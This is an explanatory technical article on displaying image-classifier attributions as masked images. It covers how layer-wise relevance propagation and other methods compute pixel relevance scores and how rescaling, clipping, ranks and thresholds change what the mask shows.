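# Masking images with attribution heatmaps to show what an image classifier uses

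## Why show a masked image instead of a heatmap

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "boat" or "horse". Attribution methods estimate how much each pixel contributed to one of these scores. People usually display these estimates, called relevance scores, as a heatmap, a second picture of the same size in which colour stands for relevance. To display them as a masked image instead, the user brings the relevance scores into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies each pixel of the photograph by its score, so that pixels with high scores keep their colours while the rest fade to black.

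Multiplying the photograph by the heatmap takes one line of code, but it is harder to tell whether the result shows what the classifier used, because the result also depends on the photograph and the attribution method.

### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of its red, green and blue light, often on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with three zeros is black. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) examines a 22-layer network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Each picture is 224 × 224 pixels, so it enters the network as an array of 150,528 numbers.

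The layers consist of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. A convolutional network uses the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so an edge or a patch of fur produces the same response wherever it appears.

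The classifier's top layer has one neuron per class. Each neuron's raw output is the logit for its class, and softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. An attribution method explains a single number, which can be either a class's logit or its probability.

The gradient of a logit is the list of its derivatives with respect to the input numbers. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes for a very small increase in one colour value of one pixel. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the logit back to the pixels. Many attribution methods are modified versions of this backward pass.

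### Which question a heatmap answers

You can make two quite different pictures to find out what a network has learned about boats. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), a tutorial based on a conference session that year, calls one an interpretation and the other an explanation.

An interpretation in their sense starts from the class. A computer searches for the input x that maximises log p(boat | x) − λ‖x‖², where the first term rewards a high probability for "boat" and the second penalises pixel values far from zero. The result is a synthetic prototype, typically a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour. It represents the class in general and isn't based on any particular photograph.

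Explaining a classifier's decision about one photograph means finding which features of the photograph contributed to it. For images, these contributions are usually shown as a heatmap. In the tutorial's example, a network classifies a photograph as "boat", and pixels with high relevance scores appear red in the heatmap. An attribution method may give each pixel three scores, one for each colour value, which Montavon and colleagues add up to get one score per pixel.

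Heatmaps differ in what they show, though. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evidence for a car in a picture from the changes that would make the picture more or less like a car. Plain gradients show the changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes up most of the tutorial, is meant to show the evidence. It passes the logit back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that produced it.

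A heatmap is also not an outline of the object. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 3. A heatmap that highlights the whole digit is of little use, because those strokes alone do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Their relevance heatmap highlights the horizontal bar in the middle and the place on the left where a stroke is missing. Someone who expects a silhouette could easily mistake a good heatmap, or a masked image made from it, for a bad one.

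### The 2017 proposal

The masking step appears in section 6.6 of the tutorial, in the version of June 2017, as the last of six practical recommendations for LRP. Montavon and colleagues call the result the "pattern" and define it as

P(x) = x ⊙ R(x)

Here x is the image, R(x) is its heatmap, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. An orange-brown pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) stays the same if its heatmap score is 1. With a score of 0.5 it becomes (100, 60, 20), a darker pixel of the same hue, and with a score of 0 it turns black.

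Raw relevance scores would not work in this formula. LRP scores add up to the logit, so a single score can exceed 1, and some variants of the method also produce negative scores for pixels that count against the class. A score of 3 would raise the red value of 200 to 600, which no screen can show. The tutorial's formula is therefore meant for scores that the user has already brought between 0 and 1 "through rescaling and/or clipping", which keeps the masked image within the original colour space. The tutorial does not specify which of the two to use, or with what limits.

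Montavon and colleagues say that LRP heatmaps are generally readable because of their spatial structure, but that masking gives a better view of cluttered scenes because it extracts the relevant pixels together with their colours. They also say that masking makes LRP results easier to compare with the output of deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two older methods that also work backwards through the network but produce image-like patterns instead of relevance scores.

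Both claims are plausible, but the tutorial offers no evidence for either. It shows no masked image, cites no experiment and reports no test with readers. It does illustrate other parts of the text, such as the previous recommendation, on explaining very large images, which has a picture of horses.

The revised version, Montavon, Samek and Müller's *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (2017), appeared online in the journal *Digital Signal Processing* in October 2017 and in print in 2018. Its title is slightly different, and its list of recommendations stops at five, leaving out the masking step and its formula without comment. The proposal therefore exists only as a short passage in the earlier version. The omission isn't necessarily a retraction, since authors cut material for many reasons.

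The revision also reverses the comparison with older methods by turning their pictures into heatmaps. Montavon and colleagues now suggest taking the absolute values of a deconvolution or guided backpropagation picture and treating them as relevance scores. Samek and colleagues had already done something similar in 2015, reducing the three colour channels of a deconvolution picture to one number per pixel. Turning a heatmap into a picture suits comparison by eye, but the reverse is more useful for research that measures which method is better, because it yields numbers that a program can rank and test, although it discards the picture's colours. The journal version also prints LRP heatmaps directly beside guided backpropagation pictures without converting either, though it does so for single handwritten digits, where there is no clutter to complicate the comparison.

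### What clutter does to a heatmap

The tutorial doesn't define "cluttered". *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design* (2021) defines clutter as the amount of irrelevant visual information in an image and measures it by counting distracting cues. The count is the sum of an object-recognition model's highest confidence for each kind of object in the picture, so a bunch of bananas scores no higher than a single banana if the rest of the picture is equally distracting.

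For heatmaps, what counts as "irrelevant" depends on the class being explained. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes a large benchmark for classifiers, mentions an image labeled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. The apple is clutter when the heatmap explains the logit for "strawberry", and vice versa.

Other objects, a busy background, or overlapping objects can make a scene cluttered in this sense. They also make objects harder for people to find. *How hard can it be?* (2017) defines the difficulty of an image as the time a person needs to decide whether it contains a given kind of object. It lists irrelevant clutter, the number of objects, their size and position, and occlusion among the factors that could affect difficulty. The study collected response times for 11,540 photographs, with backgrounds ranging from uniform to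 heavily cluttered.

Scenes with several objects are also common. In ImageNet's object detection dataset, the validation images contain an average of 2.8 annotated objects each, and the average object fills 17 per cent of the image. Sunglasses fill only 1.3 per cent on average, which is roughly 25 × 25 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

When a heatmap is shown beside its photograph, the reader has to match each highlighted area to the same place in the photograph and work out what is there. This is easy if the photograph shows one boat on open water, because a red blob in the middle is almost certainly the boat. In a photograph of a crowded kitchen, misjudging the position by twenty pixels can lead the reader to pick the newspaper instead of the sunglasses beside it. The reader can't identify the object from the heatmap alone because it shows no fur, metal or lettering.

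Heatmaps are even harder to read when objects overlap. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an image with a monkey and a spoon, where one would expect the explanation for "monkey" to concentrate on the monkey and not on the spoon. If the monkey is holding the spoon and the heatmap has a red patch at its hand, the reader has to compare outlines in two pictures to tell whether the patch follows the fingers or the handle. In a masked image, the reader would see brown fur or grey metal and might be able to tell at a glance. This only works if the scores are fine-grained enough to separate the two, because a broad patch would leave both visible.

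Masking also needs no colour scale. Smilkov and colleagues found that how scores are turned into colours can have a large effect on the impression a heatmap makes. A masked image avoids that choice, but its brightness depends on both the relevance score and the photograph's own light and shade.

### The same practice in other work

Researchers were already multiplying attributions into photographs before the tutorial, which contributed a name, a formula and a reason for the method. In November 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues showed pixel scores by scaling each pixel's brightness in proportion to its score. They calculated the score by summing the absolute values of the pixel's gradients in the three colour channels.

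Masking makes attribution scores easier to read, but a clear picture can still mislead readers about what the network needed if the scores are poor. Sundararajan and colleagues masked a photograph that a network had classified as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels in the masked image lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those regions and ran the network again, the label stayed the same and the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the gradients had failed to measure importance.

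Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients as the remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method starts from a black image, brightens it step by step into the photograph and accumulates the gradients along the way. To display the results, they combine the attributions over the colour channels and scale "the pixels in the actual image by them". The tutorial's formula, published a few months later, uses the same operation with a different attribution method. They do not mention clutter. They use the pictures to compare integrated gradients with the product of gradient and image, and judge by eye that integrated gradients better reflect the distinctive features of each photograph.

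In the same paper, Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Instead of masking the photograph, they laid the attributions over a grey copy of it, with positive scores in green and negative ones in red. This showed that the edges of lesions counted towards the network's grade while their interiors counted against it. A masked image could not have shown this, because a mask with values between 0 and 1 cannot mark a pixel as counting against the class.

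An overlay of this kind is the stronger alternative. It puts scores and image content in one place, so the reader no longer has to match highlighted regions to the photograph by eye, and it can keep the sign of the scores. But it loses the photograph's colours and tints the details the reader wants to recognise. Captum, Meta's software library for explaining neural networks, offers both overlays and masked images, along with the plain heatmap, which is its default. Its "masked_image" option adds up the attributions over the colour channels, normalises them and multiplies the photograph by the result. If a user asks for positive and negative attributions together in this mode, it stops with an error. The Captum tutorial from PyTorch, the machine-learning framework Captum runs on, recommends showing attributions in ways that relate them easily to the input, especially with large models. This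 is close to the first of the two claims from 2017, and it is also given as practical advice, without a test of which display people read more accurately.

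## How the relevance scores are computed

Masked images of the same photograph can look quite different when their relevance scores come from different methods. The 2017 tutorial proposed masking for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Fraunhofer HHI, one of the research groups that introduced LRP, dates the method to 2015 on its page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*.

### Passing the logit back

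LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass, in which the network classifies the photograph and the program stores each neuron's output, called its activation. The user picks a class to explain. The top-layer neuron for that class receives a relevance equal to its logit, and the neurons for all other classes receive 0. If the logit for "boat" is 12, there are 12 units of relevance to distribute.

The program now works backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. At each layer, it divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, according to how much each contributed. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

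The shares of a neuron's relevance always add up to the whole, so every layer, including the pixels, has the same total of 12. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

A heatmap can have the correct total and still be uninformative. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the total would be correct even if you spread the 12 units evenly over the image or gave them all to the first pixel. Whether the heatmap is informative depends on the rule for dividing each neuron's relevance.

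### Two rules and one neuron

The simplest rule in the tutorial is called α1β0:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_j a_j w⁺_jk) R_k

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is its weight in neuron k of the next layer, and R_k is the relevance already assigned to k. The symbol w⁺ stands for the weight if it is positive and for 0 otherwise. The fraction is therefore neuron j's share of the total positive input to neuron k.

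It is a special case of the αβ-rule, which also counts the inputs that pushed k downwards:

R_j = Σ_k (α a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_j a_j w⁺_jk − β a_j w⁻_jk / Σ_j a_j w⁻_jk) R_k

Here w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The user chooses α and β so that α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Inputs that raised the neuron's activation share α times its relevance, and inputs that lowered it share −β times its relevance, so the total stays the same.

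For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 1 and −1 has an output of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. If its relevance is also 1, then under α1β0 the first input gets all of the relevance because it made the only positive contribution, so the scores are (1, 0). Under α2β1, the scores are (2, −1). Both pairs add up to the neuron's relevance of 1.

For masking, the important difference is that α2β1 can produce negative scores, while α1β0 cannot as long as the explained logit is positive. With α1β0, the user only has to scale the scores down. With α2β1, the user also has to decide what to do with pixels that count against the class, since a mask has no values below 0.

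The tutorial recommends α1β0 as one of its default rules, and α2β1 if the heatmaps are too diffuse or the user needs negative scores. The evidence for this default is mixed. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, α2β1 did better than α1β0, but both did worse than the ε-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to all contributions, positive and negative. (ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.) The ranking was the same on 5,000 photographs of places.

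Montavon, Samek and Müller took part in that study, but in their tutorial a year later they still preferred α1β0, citing its stable behaviour and theoretical basis.

In the example above, the ε-rule happens to give the same scores as α2β1. If the first input is 3 instead of 2, the neuron's output and relevance both become 2, and the ε-rule gives (3, −1) while α2β1 gives (4, −2).

### Where the α1β0 rule comes from

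Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2015, provides a justification for ignoring every negative weight. A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby point. Here the nearby point is a root, meaning a set of inputs for which the neuron's relevance is 0. Each input's score is the slope for that input multiplied by the difference between the input and its value at the root.

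In the one-neuron example, you can reach a root by lowering the first input from 2 to 1 and keeping the second at 1, since 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying the distances from the root, 1 and 0, by the slopes, 1 and −1, gives (1, 0), the same result as α1β0. The α1β0 rule follows from reducing only the inputs with positive weights to find a root.

A different root gives a different rule. The root closest to (2, 1) in straight-line distance is (1.5, 1.5), which gives the scores (0.5, 0.5). Choosing the closest root produces the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the activations. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore still requires a choice, but the choice of a root is easier to argue about than the choice of a rule.

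To test the approach, Montavon and colleagues trained a small network to output 100 if an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 and 0 if it didn't. Each image also contained a distracting digit from 4 to 9. When they applied a single Taylor expansion to the whole network, the sum of the pixel scores differed from the output by 24.5 on average. Expanding each neuron separately reduced this error to 0.0. But this network had only one hidden layer, and its bias terms were zero or negative, as the theory requires. In deeper networks, the derivation relies on an approximation at each layer.

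### A special rule for pixels

The α1β0 rule works in the hidden layers of a ReLU network because activations there are never negative. But pixel values are often negative, because many programs subtract an average colour from the photograph before passing it to the network. The rule could then assign negative shares of relevance or divide by a number close to zero. It would also assign no relevance to a pixel with the value 0, even if a neuron responded because that pixel wasn't brighter.

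For the last step, from the first hidden layer to the pixels, the tutorial therefore uses a rule that takes the range of possible pixel values into account:

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i q_ij) R_j

q_ij = (x_i − l_i) w⁺_ij + (x_i − h_i) w⁻_ij

Here x_i is one colour value of a pixel, and l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest values it can take. If the weight w_ij is positive, q_ij equals (x_i − l_i) w_ij, which is never negative and measures how far the value lies above its minimum. If the weight is negative, q_ij equals (x_i − h_i) w_ij, which is also never negative and measures how far the value lies below its maximum.

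Suppose the neuron from the example takes two pixels as direct inputs and pixel values range from −2 to 2. The values of q_ij are then 4 and 1, so the scores are (0.8, 0.2). The second pixel now receives some relevance because its value of 1 suppressed the neuron less than a value of 2 would have. In the same way, a black pixel can receive relevance from a neuron that responds to darkness.

This rule also comes from choosing a root, in this case one whose colour values always stay within their limits. In the digit experiment, the w²-rule produced blurred heatmaps that didn't quite line up with the digits. The bounded rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the digits completely and lined up well. The limits have to be in the units the network receives. If a program subtracts 120 from colour values between 0 and 255, l is −120 and h is 135.

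### From colour values to one score per pixel

Each pixel's relevance score is the sum of its three colour scores, as in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016). The pixel scores still add up to the logit. The mask then dims all three colours of a pixel by the same factor.

Scores with opposite signs partly cancel when added. A pixel with scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4 gets a total of 0.2, whereas adding the absolute values would give 1.0 and make the pixel look five times as important. Combining α1β0 with the bounded pixel rule prevents this cancellation, because none of the three scores can then be negative.

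Some heatmaps are speckled or show a faint grid, for example because the first layer has noisy filters or moves across the image in large steps. For these cases, the tutorial suggests shifting the photograph by a few pixels in various directions, computing a heatmap for each version, shifting the heatmaps back and averaging them:

R*(x) = (1/|T|) Σ_τ τ⁻¹(R(τ(x)))

T is the set of shifts, |T| is their number, τ is one shift and τ⁻¹ reverses it. Speckles that change from one version to the next average out, while relevance that moves with the object remains. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction give 25 versions, so the computation takes 25 times as long.

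A user can also make a heatmap coarser. Bach and colleagues stopped applying the LRP rule at a higher layer and spread the relevance evenly over the image area that fed each neuron. They then used the coarse heatmap to set the photograph's transparency, much like the masking step in the tutorial a year later. They found that the coarse version better showed which region a classifier relied on, while the fine version better showed edges and other small cues. A coarse mask is therefore easier to read but may include pixels that played no part in the decision.

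### Other sources of relevance scores

The masking formula works with any method that gives each pixel a score. Three common alternatives to LRP differ from it in the resolution, sign and sum of their scores.

| Method | Resolution | Negative scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with α1β0 and the bounded pixel rule | Every colour value | None if the logit is positive | The logit |
| Gradient times input | Every colour value | Yes | The logit, if a ReLU network has no added constants |
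| Integrated gradients | Every colour value | Yes | The logit minus the logit of the starting image |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse grid | None | No fixed relation to the logit |

Gradient times input multiplies each colour value x_i by the derivative of the logit f with respect to it: R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP with the ε-rule in every layer gives the same result if the network uses only ReLUs. In such networks, LRP therefore differs from gradient times input only when it uses other rules. Because the scores already contain the photograph's colour values, masking the photograph with them multiplies by those values a second time.

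Gradients can also change abruptly after a small change in the input. The tutorial illustrates this with a small network that returns the larger of two inputs. For the inputs (1.01, 1), gradient times input gives (1.01, 0), and for (1, 1.01) it gives (0, 1.01). For the same two pairs, the α1β0 rule gives about (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51). A barely visible change in a photograph could therefore move a bright spot in the gradient mask from one pixel to another.

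Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging gradients between a starting image x′ and the photograph x:

R_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Here t runs from 0 at the starting image to 1 at the photograph. Integrated gradients still produces busy heatmaps, with many positive and negative scores side by side, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that compared several methods on the same networks. LRP heatmaps had fewer negative scores and tended to highlight whole features. The review used file size as a rough measure of how hard a heatmap is to read. For VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, heatmaps averaged 5,795 bytes for integrated gradients and 1,828 for LRP. LRP was also faster, producing 204 explanations per second compared with 5.8, because integrated gradients needed 25 evaluations of the network for each photograph.

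Grad-CAM, a form of class activation mapping, stops before it reaches the pixels. It uses the feature maps of a late layer, which are small grids that record where in the photograph the network detected each feature:

M = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

A^k is the k-th feature map, and its weight α_k is the average gradient of the logit over all positions in that map. The ReLU sets negative values to zero. In ResNet-50, another common convolutional network, the last feature maps of a 224 × 224 photograph measure only 7 × 7, so each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels. The user has to enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, usually by interpolating smoothly between cells. The resulting mask has soft edges and is easy to read, but it is too coarse to separate a pair of sunglasses from the newspaper beside it.

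### Different rules in different layers

Many users of LRP no longer apply one rule to all hidden layers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* recommends the γ-rule for the lower convolutional layers:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) / Σ_j a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk)) R_k

The number γ controls how strongly the rule favours positive contributions. When γ is 0, the rule divides relevance in proportion to all contributions, much like the ε-rule. As γ grows, the rule approaches α1β0. In the one-neuron example, a γ of 0.25 gives roughly (1.67, −0.67), between the (2, −1) of the ε-rule and the (1, 0) of α1β0. The denominator may also include the neuron's added constant, which then absorbs part of the relevance.

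*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used LRP to look for flaws in image classifiers. It applied the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle layers and the bounded pixel rule near the input. Near the output, the ε-rule takes negative weights into account. These weights help to distinguish classes, which matters because some LRP rules produce similar heatmaps for different classes. The γ-rule reduces noise in the middle layers.

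*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a similar recipe that Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed as best practice in 2020. In the fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, the recipe divides relevance in proportion to all contributions. In the convolutional layers, it uses the αβ-rule. One variant adds a flat rule at the bottom of the network, which divides each neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, so a black pixel gets as much relevance as a white one within the patch that a neuron covers. Because "LRP" can refer to different combinations of rules, anyone who publishes a masked image should say which rules produced it.

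### Vision transformers

The 2017 tutorial recommends LRP mainly for convolutional ReLU networks, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers. These cut the photograph into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An attention layer compares the tokens and uses softmax to turn the comparisons into attention weights. Each token's new content is a sum of the other tokens' contents multiplied by these weights.

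Attention layers cause a problem for LRP because its rules assume that the weights are fixed after training. Attention weights depend on the photograph, so an attention layer multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token, as the main reasons earlier explanations of transformers were unreliable. Its solution, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants during the backward pass.

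In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also send relevance through the attention weights. Where the layer multiplies an attention weight by a token's content, each gets half of the relevance. For softmax, they derive the rule R_i = x_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j), where x_i is an input to softmax, s_i is the matching output and R′ is the relevance of the outputs. A constant term absorbs some of the relevance, which they consider appropriate because softmax gives non-zero outputs even if all its inputs are zero.

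Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on a vision transformer by removing parts of the image, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measuring the gap between the two resulting curves. A larger gap is better. AttnLRP scored 6.19, compared with 1.54 for integrated gradients, 0.80 for gradient times input and 0.27 for a version of Grad-CAM adapted to transformers. CP-LRP, an older method, scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule. Most of AttnLRP's improvement over CP-LRP therefore came from the γ-rule, and its new treatment of attention added very little on this network.

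AttnLRP also loses much of the total relevance, which is supposed to stay fixed. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that AttnLRP's softmax rule preserved only 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP preserved 0.82. But on one standard transformer, AttnLRP's rule was better at locating the object. Location probably matters more for a mask, because scaling the scores to between 0 and 1 discards the total anyway. However, this also means that a masked image can't show when the total is badly wrong. Nishankar and colleagues found that with a simple extension of AttnLRP, the total fell to zero or grew several times too large on several newer transformers, while the heatmaps still highlighted the right object.

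These newer networks merge patches or restrict attention to small windows, and AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, could apply it to only one of the seven transformers in their benchmark. HiLRP, which came out a month later, breaks these networks into four basic kinds of operation and gives each its own rule. On EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a calculation that requires less computation, HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in 97 per cent of images, compared with 55 per cent for competing methods. This test is easy to pass when objects are large and central. Nishankar and colleagues note that a fixed blob in the middle of the image, computed without using the photograph, also scores extremely well, so we can learn little from the result about cluttered scenes.

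*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a more general approach and applies LRP to the record of elementary operations that machine-learning software already keeps for computing gradients. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier LRP methods for transformers also ignored the relevance of the signals that tell the model where each patch belongs in the image, so the total relevance did not stay fixed. This relevance is awkward to show in a mask because a patch's position has no colour to display.

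The pixel layer also needs care in transformers, because some current programs, including HiLRP, finish by multiplying the gradient by the input, which gives a colour value of 0 no relevance. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) encountered this problem when applying AttnLRP software to photographs with colour values between 0 and 1, where black pixels automatically scored 0. The study therefore measured each pixel's contribution relative to the photograph's average colour. Black pixels can then receive relevance, but pixels of exactly the average colour get none.

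## How rescaling and clipping change the mask

Scores outside 0 to 1 can produce wrong colours that look like real ones. Captum, for example, clips colour values above 255 to 255 before it displays a picture, so a score of 3 would turn the orange-brown pixel (200, 120, 40) pale yellow (255, 255, 120). A negative score gives negative colour values, and clipping those to 0 makes the pixel black, as a score of 0 would.

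Rescaling and clipping, the two remedies that Montavon and colleagues mention, can give very different results. Suppose six pixels have the relevance scores −1.00, 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 4.00. The first counts against the class, the second is irrelevant, the next three give modest support and the last is an outlier. All six are the same light grey, (200, 200, 200), in the photograph, so any difference between them in the masked image comes from the mask. The table lists the mask values that seven procedures give these pixels.

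| Procedure | −1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop negatives, divide by the maximum | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Clip to the range 0 to 0.40, divide by 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop negatives, divide by the maximum, take the square root | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Replace scores by ranks | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Keep the highest-scoring half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
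| Min-max rescaling | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Absolute values, divide by the maximum | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |

### Outliers

The simplest procedure sets negative scores to 0 and divides the rest by the largest score:

m_i = max(R_i, 0) / max_j R_j

Here R_i is the relevance score of pixel i and m_i is its mask value. The mask keeps the order and ratios of the positive scores, so a pixel with twice the relevance is twice as bright. It loses the negative scores and the total relevance, but multiplying the mask by the divisor recovers the positive scores.

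In the example, the outlier makes the other three supporting pixels almost invisible. Their grey values fall from 200 to about 3, 10 and 20, which look black on most screens. The mask is accurate in one sense, because the outlier holds 4.00 of the 4.65 units of positive relevance, but a reader would conclude that the network used only that pixel.

Real heatmaps have outliers too. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average, and that a heatmap may look almost entirely black unless the user caps them. Clipping does this by setting a limit c:

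m_i = min(max(R_i, 0), c) / c

With c = 0.40, the three pixels with modest positive scores get grey values of 25, 100 and 200. Clipping preserves the ratios between scores up to the limit but removes all differences above it. The pixels with scores of 0.40 and 4.00 therefore look equally important, although the second contributed ten times as much as the first.

The user therefore has to choose the limit. Smilkov and colleagues found the 99th percentile sufficient. At that limit, the top 1 per cent of pixels, about 500 in a 224 × 224 image, share the maximum brightness. This works only if the outliers make up less than 1 per cent of the image. In the six-pixel example, the outlier is a sixth of all pixels, so the limit would have to drop to the 80th percentile to reach 0.40.

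Captum caps outliers by their share of the relevance instead of their share of the pixels. It sorts the scores by size, adds them up from the smallest and sets the limit at the score where the sum reaches 98 per cent of the total. In a heatmap with thousands of small scores, this caps the few largest. In the example, it has no effect, because the sum of the positive scores reaches 98 per cent only at the outlier. The user would have to raise the outlier setting from 2 per cent to 87 per cent to get a limit of 0.40. The more a pixel dominates the heatmap, the harder it is to cap with this rule. Seldon, a company that publishes explanation software, documents the same rule with the same default.

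### Curves, ranks and thresholds

A power curve reduces the effect of outliers without cutting anything off. After dropping the negative scores and dividing by the maximum, the user raises each value to a power p between 0 and 1:

m_i = (max(R_i, 0) / max_j R_j)^p

With p = 0.5, this is a square root, which astronomers can also use to display faint objects next to bright ones, as in Astropy's *Image stretching and normalization*. In the example, the grey values of the modestly supportive pixels rise to about 22, 45 and 63, so they become visible while the outlier remains the brightest. The curve preserves the order of the positive scores but compresses their ratios, so a pixel with four times the relevance of another is only twice as bright. It also brightens noise, since a pixel with 1 per cent of the maximum relevance appears at 10 per cent of its brightness.

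Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, use a curve that works like a soft limit:

m_i = tanh(αR_i + β)

The constants α and β depend on the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores, and the curve is meant to map those percentiles to about 0.1 and 0.9. Beyond the 90th percentile, the curve keeps rising but gradually flattens. If the percentiles were 0 and 0.40, the last two pixels in the example would get 0.90 and just under 1, so the reader could still tell which scored higher. But an irrelevant pixel would get 0.1 instead of 0, and the opposing pixel would get almost −1, which a mask can't show. Li and colleagues designed the curve for heatmaps that keep negative values.

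Rank-based scaling replaces each score by the share of other pixels that score lower:

m_i = (number of pixels with a lower score) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels. This rescaling preserves only the order of the scores. The six pixels get evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, whether the highest score is 0.41 or 4,000. If no two pixels have the same score, half the pixels in every photograph keep more than half their brightness, however few pixels the network used.

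Ranks are more useful for combining heatmaps whose scores have different units. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) averaged heatmaps from several attribution methods for networks that detect damaged barley grains. Before averaging, they mapped each heatmap's scores onto the same bell curve, keeping their order, so that the method with the largest numbers would not dominate.

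A hard threshold is even coarser. It keeps a fixed share of the pixels, such as the highest-scoring half, and blacks out the rest, so the mask shows only which of the two groups each pixel belongs to. The advantage is that every visible pixel keeps its original colour and brightness. However, the fixed share can be too large when the object is small. If the network relied only on a pair of sunglasses covering 625 of the 50,176 pixels in an image, keeping half of the image would also show more than 24,000 pixels that the network did not use.

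TruLens' *Visualization Methods*, which documents another explanation library, describes a milder version. This version blurs the scores, then fades everything at or below a chosen percentile, by default the 50th, to an opacity of 0.2. The faded background helps readers see where the visible pieces belong in the scene.

### Scores below zero

Min-max rescaling moves the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

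m_i = (R_i − min_j R_j) / (max_j R_j − min_j R_j)

This preserves the order of all scores, including negative ones, and the relative size of the gaps between them, but it moves the zero point. In the example, the irrelevant pixel gets a mask value of 0.20 and appears at a fifth of its original brightness, hardly darker than the pixel with a score of 0.40. One strongly negative pixel can brighten the whole background. If the opposing pixel had a score of −4.00 instead of −1.00, the irrelevant pixel would appear at half its original brightness.

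*Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) applied min-max rescaling to heatmaps from several methods and plotted how often each value occurred. For two versions of LRP with negative scores, the values formed a bell shape around 0.5. For Grad-CAM, gradients and deep Taylor decomposition, most values were very small. Masks made from these values would show most of the photograph at around half brightness for the two LRP versions and nearly black for the others. A reader could conclude that the methods give different answers about how much of the image the network used, when the difference may only reflect which methods produce negative scores.

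Taking absolute values keeps zero at zero but removes the sign. The opposing pixel in the example gets a mask value of 0.25, which makes it two and a half times as bright as the strongest of the modestly supporting pixels. A reader would mistake it for important evidence in favour of the class.

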